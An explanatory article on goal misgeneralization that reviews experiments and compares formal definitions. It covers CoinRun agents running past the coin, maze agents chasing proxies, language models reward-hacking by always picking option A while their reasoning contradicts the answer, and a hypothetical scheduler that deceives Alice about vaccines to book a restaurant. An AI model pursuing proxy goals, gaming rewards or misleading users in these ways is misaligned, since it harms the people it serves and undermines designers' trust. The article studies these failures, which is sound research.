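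Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with the same number of levels and steps, then tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved right, in some cases while jumping, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent's lead of 3.63 points probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they watched, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in plain view behind it. Their company, Aligned AI, was presenting its own method for correcting the failure, so it had an interest in showing that the standard agent failed. But the result agrees with the original one, and the comparison with the crude program helps show how often an agent can get the coin without aiming for it.

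### What the network had learned

This behaviour would also make sense if the agent had learned to go to the wall rather than to the right, since the coin lay next to a tall wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, or turned back after passing through it. Instead, the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

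The wall did affect the critic, another part of the system. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses an actor, which is the policy and chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. When a move turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. After training, the actor plays without the critic, but researchers can still read the critic's estimates.

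Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, where the coin used to be. The agent then moved on into states the critic rated lower.

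The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the critic's value estimates tracked the end wall, and the actor moved as far right as possible. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the correct values. This complicates any plan to identify an agent's goal by looking inside it, because someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

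### Cheese, lines and gems

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze game, where its proxy goal was a location rather than the direction the CoinRun agent had followed. The agent appears as a mouse and is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the upper right corner.

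In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match the colour of its old target or the shape, but not both. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes in which the only way to the gem led through the red line. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers intended. If they wanted the agent to seek lines, it pursued the wrong goal, but it could not have learned this from the training mazes.

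In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether the 89% figure means that such agents go by colour, and arrived at a different explanation. They first noticed that the original test was flawed, because the software shrinks each picture before the network receives it, which made the lines vanish about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects, used five-by-five mazes without dead ends, and still found that most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

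The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents now preferred the line to the gem. This happened because a picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either of those grids alone, and which one it comes to rely on is arbitrary. To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line it learned to find. An agent that relies on the red grid can't make out the green line so easily, so it goes to the gem.

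Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training levels. On plain black backgrounds, roughly half the agents then preferred a red line and the rest a green one. Most of the agents were equally competent. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random moves. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, just one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer could easily have missed it even after training the system a hundred times.

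In maze experiments by Brown and Young, shape usually mattered more than colour, which is another reason not to generalise from the 89%. They also found that old goals can outlast the training that produced them. Some of their agents learned to reach one object and then trained for a further three million steps with a different one. Features of the first object still attracted them afterwards, even features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, training strengthened its pull, and the agents learned less about the second object's new features. The order of training could therefore change which object an agent preferred.

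These preferences were not random, though. Brown and Young built a simple model with ten variables, one for each colour or shape, and simulated how training would change them. After being fitted to agents trained on a single object, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. They used one type of network in one type of maze and trained only one agent for each training history.

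### Keys without chests

In these games, the proxy and the intended goal coincided perfectly in training, but goal misgeneralization can occur without a perfect match. In Keys and Chests, another maze game, the agent picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where keys were scarce and picking up every one led to more reward. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

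The agents made detours to collect all the keys before they opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. This delayed the reward and so reduced its value. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

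Unlike running past a coin, collecting keys is part of the intended task. The agent had learned to pursue a means to the goal as if it were the goal. A person watching it in the training mazes would have seen nothing wrong.

### Following the wrong leader

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in a wider range of systems. In one example, an agent had to visit several places in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order and sometimes dropped out partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the expert and did about as well as the expert.

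The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the places in the worst possible order. The agent followed it too, and Shah and colleagues report that it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. This took skill, because the agent had to keep up with its partner and reliably reach the wrong places.

The agent also observed its own rewards, including every penalty, so in principle it could have worked out that it was going to the wrong places. It kept following its partner anyway. Its partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never been rewarded for learning to abandon a partner when penalties began. The 2016 section called for systems to have information about how badly they were doing, but this agent had exact and immediate information of that kind and still did not change its behavior.

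### Shields, trees and redundant questions

In Monster Gridworld, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster attacks an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. The best plan is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after most of the monsters had gone, so it got fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps had experienced the quiet period after the monsters, and they switched to apples. The rules and the reward were the same for all three agents. The short episodes lacked only the later part of the game, which the designers might have thought was no different from the earlier part.

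In Tree Gridworld, the agent learns continuously, with no separate deployment stage, and gets a reward for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left standing, so the best long-term policy is to leave enough of them. At first, the agent is too slow to run short of trees, and chopping as fast as possible is a good goal. As it gets better, it keeps that goal and clears the forest, leaving almost nothing to chop. The agent's own improvement changed the conditions, without any move to a new environment.

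Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues' companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, gives the example of Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. The researchers prompted Gopher with worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the value of each unknown in an expression and then evaluate the expression. Every example contained two unknowns. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as the sum of two numbers, it asked a redundant question before answering, for instance what one of the numbers was. The examples fit "ask for what you need to know" and "always ask something before you answer" equally well.

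Gopher's mistake shows that the problem can arise without any change to a model's weights. A handful of examples in a prompt served as the training data, and like the 100,000 levels of CoinRun, they did not distinguish the intended goal from the one the model pursued. The mistake is harmless, and it may seem a stretch to speak of a goal here.

InstructGPT is the example closest to a commercial product, but also the least certain case of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained this language model with human ratings of its answers to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. It sometimes gave informative answers to requests for help with something harmful. If the raters had scored its training answers correctly and harmful requests were rare, this would be goal misgeneralization, because the model would have learned to be informative, which was nearly always right during training. If the raters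 had rewarded harmful answers, it would be reward misspecification. Shah and colleagues leave open which it was. The published behaviour can't settle the question, because the two explanations differ only in what happened during training.

### Conditions for the failure

Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization only if two conditions hold. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work elsewhere. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and becomes incompetent when anything changes. There must also be a proxy for the intended goal that stops matching it in the new environment.

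Langosco and colleagues note that almost every real task meets both conditions, but that an agent may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends mostly on inductive biases, which they expect to favour proxies that use simpler features or come up more often than the reward. In Keys and Chests, for example, an agent must pick up a key before it can open a chest. They compare this to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

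The variety in training that makes an agent capable does not by itself determine its goal. The CoinRun training levels varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, and the agent learned to handle all of these, but the coin's placement stayed the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

A few such levels may not always be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the cheese and key games as simple grid mazes and added a game in which the cheese usually lies on a dish. They varied the share of training mazes in which the proxy and the real goal call for different behavior from zero to 100%. With standard training, agents in the corner-cheese and key games pursued the proxy unless this share was at least about 10%. In the dish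 game, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

They also worked out why rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. Suppose that rewards are scaled so that an agent gets between 0 and 1 in each maze, and that the proxy misleads it in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in these, so

$$\text{average loss in training} \le \alpha$$

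If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 reward on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible policy. If it can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then it may produce a mouse that always runs to the corner. In use, the cheese might nearly always be elsewhere, and the same policy could then fail nearly every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that this proves only that the failure is possible. It doesn't show which of the acceptable policies training will produce.

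*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised system that contains several fixed policies and uses each with some probability, which reinforcement learning adjusts. The probability of any policy that earns less than the highest average reward falls towards zero. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, those that started with a higher probability gain a growing lead over the others. If real networks behave at all like this, a slight initial tendency to run right would grow during CoinRun training, even though running to the coin would have earned exactly as much.

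### Language models built to fail

Barzdukas and colleagues also deliberately produced an extreme failure. They put "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each question in a set of multiple-choice science questions, then trained a small language model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, on examples of two personas. One persona answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, and the other did the reverse. The trained model adopted each persona about half the time.

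The next stage was reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to Gemma's original 65%. Accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same in both sets apart from the label, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. Training had selected the persona that refuses B questions, because that persona also answered A questions. Someone who saw only the score of zero would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

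In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it remained poor at tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to look much like this, because they themselves put the bad policies into the model. They offer the experiment as proof that a model can do well in training and still behave badly elsewhere in this way.

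Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, came closer to the coin experiment because they did not plant the wrong policy. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 school mathematics problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct answer was always option A. The models were rewarded only for correct answers, but they could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by simply picking A. They were then tested on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

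Many of the models picked A nearly every time. Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta, went from picking A on 26% of questions to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, little better than guessing. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, from Alibaba, picked A 99% of the time. It also often picked A on questions that had nothing to do with mathematics. On a 50-question test that included biology, logic and management, it picked A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for versions trained with shuffled answers.

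Mishra and colleagues looked at the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, to check whether a model that always picks A had forgotten how to do the mathematics. In some cases the reasoning reached the right number and the model still picked A, once after writing that A was wrong. The measured rate depends heavily on the counting method. For Qwen2.5-3B after the biased training, a program that compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer found this mismatch in 19% of the test problems, while a language model judge found it in 66%. When the model was trained with shuffled answers instead, the same two methods gave 0% and 6%. Even the 19% is hard to explain as lost ability.

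"Pick A" is a poor sort of goal and takes no skill to pursue. The coin-collecting agent used its skills to reach the wrong place, whereas these models did the mathematics correctly and then ignored the result. But underspecification caused both failures.

### How common it is

Most of these examples can't show how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice, because researchers designed the conditions to produce it. Langosco and colleagues fixed the coin at the end of every level to create a proxy, and Mishra and colleagues put every correct answer under A. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples have this limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the agent that ignored its coin to explain the idea, several years after the experiment.

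Even training designed to produce the failure did not produce it in every model. In the multiple-choice experiment, the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems after the same training, in which the correct answer was always A. Size alone did not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B failed almost completely but is bigger than several models that were less affected. Mishra and colleagues concluded that a model's accuracy before such training does not show how susceptible it will be, so researchers have to train it to find out.

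## Does the later definition fit the 2016 paper's own examples?

The section on distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives six examples of systems that go wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A cleaning robot washes a pet with soap, or uses harsh factory cleaners in an office. An agent overloads a power grid. A classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, a language model writes offensive text, and a vision system wrongly reports that a route is clear. The description "competent but pursuing the wrong goal" is too loose to sort these cases. The two 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization each give a formal definition, but the two definitions classify some of these cases differently.

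### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. In one, the system is an agent that acts to earn some reward $R$. In the other, it is a device $d$, a fixed rule that turns whatever it observes into an action, with no goal behind it. The evidence is a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that the system produces. Nobody knows beforehand which reward or which rule to consider, so the comparison averages over all of them:

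$$P_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

Here the weights $w(R)$ and $w(d)$ are priors, the probabilities that researchers assign to each reward and each device before they watch the system. The term $P(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce that trajectory, and $P(\tau \mid d)$ is the same for the device $d$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and if, on average over its trajectories there, $P_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > P_{\text{device}}(\tau)$. In other words, the policy fails, but it looks more like something pursuing a goal than like a reflex. Bayes' rule then indicates which goal:

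$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R)$$

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was equally likely to be the goal. An agent took the best move towards its goal, except that it moved at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. A device detected only the kind of square it was facing (empty, wall, start or goal) and had a fixed response to each kind, with the same chance of moving at random.

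Suppose a system makes 20 moves, each the only best move towards one particular square. An agent with the goal of reaching that square makes each move with probability $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$. Averaged over $\varepsilon$, its probability of making all 20 moves is about 0.063. With 400 possible goals, the agent mixture therefore gives the path a probability of at least 0.063/400, or about 1 in 6,300. Random moves would produce the path about once in a trillion attempts, and a device whose only input is the next cell can't have a much higher chance of producing it if the path has several turns.

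The results for four kinds of trajectory are below, as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable trajectory.

| Trajectory | $-\log P_{\text{agent}}$ | $-\log P_{\text{device}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
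| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows goal misgeneralization. The difference between 30 and 14.1 means the trajectory is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. In the third row, which shows a capability failure, the device mixture fits slightly better, and the probability that an agent produced the trajectory falls to about 7%.

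The researchers generated these trajectories from simple rules that imitate each kind of behaviour, not from trained networks, so the table shows that the formula gives the expected answer in clear cases. Langosco and colleagues concede that for anything much larger than a grid, a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and the sums quickly become impossible to compute. Nobody could run the calculation for a cleaning robot, although one can still ask informally whether a goal or a reflex better explains its behaviour.

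### A definition that uses tuning

The definition that Shah and colleagues give needs no priors. It starts with capability. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a new model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the prompt or fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it already amounts to doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization then has three conditions, all of which concern the new setting:

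1. The model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

In the flight-booking example, tuning means changing the three weights by hand. With the weights [1, 0, 0], the assistant would always book the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that task. It has no information about daytime legs, so no weights would make it choose the flight with the fewest, and it is not capable of that task.

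Langosco and colleagues set no condition like the first. Shah and colleagues added it because a system that can't do the intended job in the new setting has a capability failure, whatever else it seems to be doing. For their own demonstrations, they also required a nearly optimal score on some non-trivial task, so that "do whatever it is doing" would not count as a goal. They call their account of capability provisional, and it sets no limit on how much tuning counts as "quick".

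### The six examples

As written, none of the six examples clearly meets all three conditions. Amodei and colleagues describe each one in a sentence or less, and they wrote without either definition in mind.

| Example | Cause given or implied in 2016 | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-grid agent | False perception that a region lacks power | No |
| "Is this route clear?" check | Vision system given unfamiliar data | No |
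| Medical classifier | Not stated | Undecided |
| Offensive language model | Confident misjudgement of its own text | Undecided |
| Harsh cleaners in an office | Materials that worked well in factories | Undecided, but fits on one reading |
| Pet washed with soap | No experience of pets | Undecided, but fits on one reading |

The power-grid agent is the clearest example that doesn't fit the later definition. It "incorrectly but confidently perceives" a shortage and concludes that an overload is unlikely. If the region really were short of power, sending more would be the right decision. The agent also fails Shah and colleagues' first condition, since it can't run the grid well in the new environment until someone fixes its perception.

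The formula of Langosco and colleagues handles this case less well. It would probably count an agent that skilfully routes more and more power to one region as an example of goal misgeneralization, because the agent earns low reward and "send power to that region" would explain its behaviour far better than any reflex. The formula compares the agent's trajectory with those of agents that perceive their surroundings correctly, so an agent acting sensibly on a false belief can look like an agent with a different goal.

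The route check is one component of a larger system. If it misses a box on the floor and the robot drives into the box, the robot's goal didn't fail, because the robot was still choosing clear routes based on the information it had. The vision system is itself a classifier, so the same uncertainty applies to it as to the medical classifier if it mistook some proxy for a clear path.

Whether the medical classifier fits depends on why it was wrong. Shah and colleagues are willing to describe some image classifiers as having misgeneralized goals. One system for skin lesions was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph included a ruler, and they describe its learned goal as "detect rulers". Another system, for chest X-rays, was more likely to predict pneumonia in images from hospitals with sicker patients, and they describe its goal as "detect hospital". A confident misdiagnosis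 with a cause like this would fit their reading. If the new scans were blurrier than the old ones and the classifier could not interpret them, the error would be an ordinary capability failure.

The language model could have gone wrong in at least three ways. Its training text may have been full of offensive remarks, in which case it did what training rewarded and the objective was at fault. It may have been unable to recognise offence in an unfamiliar context. Or it may have learned to put being informative or amusing ahead of being polite, because these rarely conflicted during training. There are similar possible explanations for why InstructGPT gave shoplifting advice. One of its developers guessed, in a private exchange with Shah and colleagues, that the human raters had disagreed about such answers, with some preferring the harmful one. If so, the training signal was neither clearly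 right nor clearly wrong.

The example of harsh cleaning products comes closer to fitting the later definition. In a factory, a robot may choose the same product whether its goal is "remove the dirt" or "remove the dirt without damaging anything", because a concrete floor can withstand it. A robot that learned the first goal would competently remove the dirt from an office desk but strip the varnish too. A little tuning might make it choose a milder soap, so all three conditions could hold. But the robot might instead have the right goal and wrongly expect desks to be as tough as concrete.

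The robot might also have no real goal. A robot that sprays the same product whenever it faces dirt is almost exactly what Langosco and colleagues call a device. This reading fits the 2016 paper fairly well, because Amodei and colleagues introduce their examples by warning about "heuristics and intuitions" that people wrongly expect to carry over to new situations.

### Telling the robot the truth

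In the 2016 paper, the robot has never seen pets before and tries to wash them with soap, "leading to predictably bad results". This could be due to what the robot believes or what it is trying to do.

Suppose the designers value a clean rug at +1 and a soaped dog at −50, and leaving something alone counts as 0. Robot A has learned these values correctly, but it has never seen a dog and is 99% sure that the shaggy thing on the floor is a rug. It therefore expects washing to be worth

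$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-50) = 0.49$$

This is better than 0, so it starts washing. Robot B recognises that the thing is an animal. But everything dirty in its training was washable, and it has learned to value washing anything dirty at +1, so it starts washing too. The two robots also behaved identically in every pet-free building where their designers tested them.

Now someone tells both robots that this is a live dog and that soap will hurt it. If Robot A accepts this, the expected value of washing drops to −50 and it stops, because it has the intended goal and was acting on a false belief. For Robot B the expected value is still +1, so it carries on, because its goal never excluded pets.

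For the test to work, the message must contain facts rather than an order. A robot trained to obey would put the sponge down at the word "stop", whatever its goal. The facts should also be about consequences, because a robot with the goal of washing dirty objects might stop when told that a dog isn't an object, even if it gives no weight to the dog's pain. The tester must also check that the robot has understood the information. If it keeps washing the dog but afterwards waits for the dog to move before vacuuming, it has evidently understood that the dog is alive. If its behaviour doesn't change at all, it may be unable to use what it heard, and the test has failed to distinguish the two explanations.

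Amodei and colleagues nearly state this test. Their overview places distributional shift among the accidents that would not happen if the system had "perfect beliefs". Robot A's failure fits that description. Robot B's failure has the cause they give for such accidents, insufficient training data, but perfect beliefs would not prevent it. It does not belong with side effects or reward hacking either, because the designers' objective was right, so the 2016 classification has no proper place for it.

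The agent with the misleading partner faced something like this test, since it kept following the partner even though it could observe every penalty it received. But penalties are a crude way to inform an agent of the truth, and the agent may never have learned to infer anything from them.

### The scheduler

A hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues leaves no such doubt. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI system learns to arrange Alice's social life. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" fit the training data equally well. When the pandemic begins, Alice prefers video calls. The system has this information but still books restaurants.

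In Shah and colleagues' imagined dialogue, Alice asks for a video call, and the system replies that she must be missing the curry at her usual Thai restaurant. When she says she doesn't want to get sick, the system falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease, and she agrees to go. The system has all the relevant facts and uses its knowledge of Alice to overcome her objection.

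The scheduler therefore resembles Robot B. Its designers never saw the problem because no training example included a pandemic. Shah and colleagues call a feature that is the same in every training example "fixed", and the absence of pets could be another. But Amodei and colleagues warn of agents committing harmful actions that they do "not realize are harmful", whereas the scheduler knows which outcome Alice wants to avoid. Better calibration would not help the scheduler, because its only error is the goal it pursues.

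Shah and colleagues made up the scheduler, so it is not evidence that real systems behave this way. It does show that their definition is meant to include failures in which a system has the knowledge to act as intended but does something else. None of the six examples from 2016 clearly contains such a system.

### Sub-agents and coherent bad policies

Some passages outside the section on distributional shift come closer to goal misgeneralization. The most striking is a footnote about hierarchical reinforcement learning in the discussion of scalable oversight. In this approach, a top-level agent delegates parts of its task to sub-agents and rewards them for completing those parts. Amodei and colleagues note that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as people may worry that the top-level agent's actions don't serve theirs. They call this an "intriguing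 analogy" but don't develop it.

The footnote describes a competent system whose goal differs from that of whoever set it to work. This resembles mesa-optimization, in which a trained model searches for ways to achieve an objective that it represents internally. But the footnote's sub-agents are there by design, and each has an explicit reward. If a sub-agent behaves badly because its reward poorly captures what the top-level agent needs, the problem is reward misspecification at the sub-agent's level. The footnote doesn't mention a change of conditions or a goal that departs from a correct reward.

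The same part of the paper discusses learned proxies. If a cleaning robot's true reward is a detailed human inspection, which happens only rarely, it could learn to use visible dirt to predict what the inspection would find. Amodei and colleagues add that the robot has to learn "the conditions under which those proxies are valid". A robot that learned the proxy but not its limits would be in much the same position as the coin-collecting agent. But they treat learned proxies mainly as a way to reduce human effort, and do not suggest that a robot might keep pursuing a proxy after it stops being reliable.

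In its section on safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that an agent that explores by following one consistent plan for a long time could do more damage than one that tries random actions, because "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions". Shah and colleagues make the same comparison between random movement and the agent that followed a bad partner. Langosco and colleagues likewise argue that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, whereas a capable one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The 2016 paper therefore anticipates the reason for worrying about competent failures, but applies it to a different problem, the harm an agent can do while it is still trying things out to learn.

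### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

All these verdicts assume that we can tell a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that is incompetent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is never enough to tell them apart. Their paper was about how machines might learn what people want, but the argument applies to any agent that may be irrational.

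They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only $\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. So one can always say that the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin but was very bad at getting it.

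That explanation seems contrived, and the natural response is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A robot that values washing dogs and is good at it behaves exactly like a robot that hates washing dogs and gets every decision backwards. The second description needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is hardly more complex than the first. Watching the robot in more environments can't show which description is right. The argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language for measuring complexity, and nobody has settled what that means. Still, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers must make assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't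 supply.

The definition of Langosco and colleagues assumes that agents make the best move apart from random lapses, so the formula leaves out agents that err systematically. This assumption is sensible for small agents in mazes but much less safe for the power-grid agent, whose errors all come from the same false perception.

Hadshar (2023) raises a related doubt in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, arguing that the published examples show only that systems behave as if they had learned the wrong goal. Hadshar quotes an interview in which Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, says that researchers can present a system as having learned the wrong goal but can't say that it has learned a goal at all, since it may be following "the wrong heuristic or something". Hadshar suggests that the distinction may not matter much, because a sufficiently capable system that acts as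 if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes.

The definition is even harder to apply to classifiers. Hadshar points out that the skin-lesion system that learned to look for rulers will also fail to recognise malignant tumours in more varied photographs. It is accurate to call it either a competent ruler detector or an incompetent tumour detector. Langosco and colleagues kept to reinforcement learning partly for this reason. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal corresponds to the reward, but a classifier has no such division.

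Shah and colleagues' use of tuning partly answers the question. If the lesion classifier is retrained on a small set of photographs without rulers and becomes accurate after far fewer examples than an untrained network would need, it had already learned a lot about tumours but was not using it. If it needs just as many, it had never learned to recognise tumours, and the failure is a capability failure. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an observer who knows the policy perfectly but nothing else about the agent. That observer would not have this evidence, because two classifiers can give the same output for every possible image and still differ in how fast they learn something new.

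Prompts can provide similar evidence without retraining. Changing the label on a science question showed that Barzdukas and colleagues' small language model could answer it.

However, tuning can show what a system is able to do, but not what it was trying to do before. A few hundred pictures of dogs marked "do not wash" would probably correct both Robot A and Robot B. Quick success would show that both had the necessary skills, but the designers still wouldn't know which kind of robot they had started with.

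The same difficulty affects predictions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each one does to its patients. The patients then also start taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One internal model of the disease implies that the first treatment will succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. Another implies 80% for the first and 40% for the second. Both models are consistent with everything the system has seen and done, so someone who has only watched it can't predict which treatment it will choose.

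The system in this example has a known goal, but Bellot and colleagues also consider the possibility that it has learned a proxy instead. They measure how strongly the system prefers one treatment to the other on a scale from −1 to 1. With a known goal, past behaviour shows that its preference for the second treatment can't be lower than −0.4. If the system pursues a proxy that indicates health at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the limit drops to −0.64. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to the goal, the limit is −1, so past behaviour rules out nothing. A designer who suspects goal misgeneralization can therefore infer less from past behaviour than one who knows the system's goal.

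### Measuring goal-directedness

Recent work tries to get further by measuring skill or belief separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has. Rohin Shah is one of the researchers. For any given task, their measure is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

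where $V$ is the model's average reward on the task, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random actions, and $V_{\text{full}}$ is the best average that a system with the same capabilities could reach. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could measure a single block when it had nothing else to do, and used this to simulate how tall its towers should be. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's skill would give 18, and it actually reaches 16.5, its score is 0.5.

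Most of the eight models tested in early 2025, all since superseded, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Unlike a raw score, this measure separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability. A system that does worse than random gets a negative score, as the agent that followed a bad partner would if the task were to visit places in the right order. But the measure can only be used once a goal has been specified. A low score for the pet-washing robot would show that it was not using its skills for the designers' purpose, but not what else it was using them for.

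In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. They use the example of a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random counts as a perfect cheese-seeker. Even when there is cheese, the goal might be this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger, and it is unclear how specifically an observer should describe it. They argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, because researchers still have to choose which examples of goal-directed systems to train a detector on.

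This is a good argument against expecting one true description of a system's goal, but designers face a narrower question, which it affects less. Shah and colleagues note that the flight assistant's behaviour is consistent with both the weights [1, −5, 2] and the weights [0.999, −5, 2], and they ignore the difference because it doesn't matter to Alice. Similarly, the pet-washing robot's designers only need to distinguish goals that would lead it to spare dogs from goals that wouldn't.

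To do that, they would have to know what the robot believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of this check on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. They also trained a probe, a small separate network that uses the model's internal activity to reconstruct where the model believes it, the goal and the walls are. They could then check whether each bad move would have been a good one on the reconstructed map.

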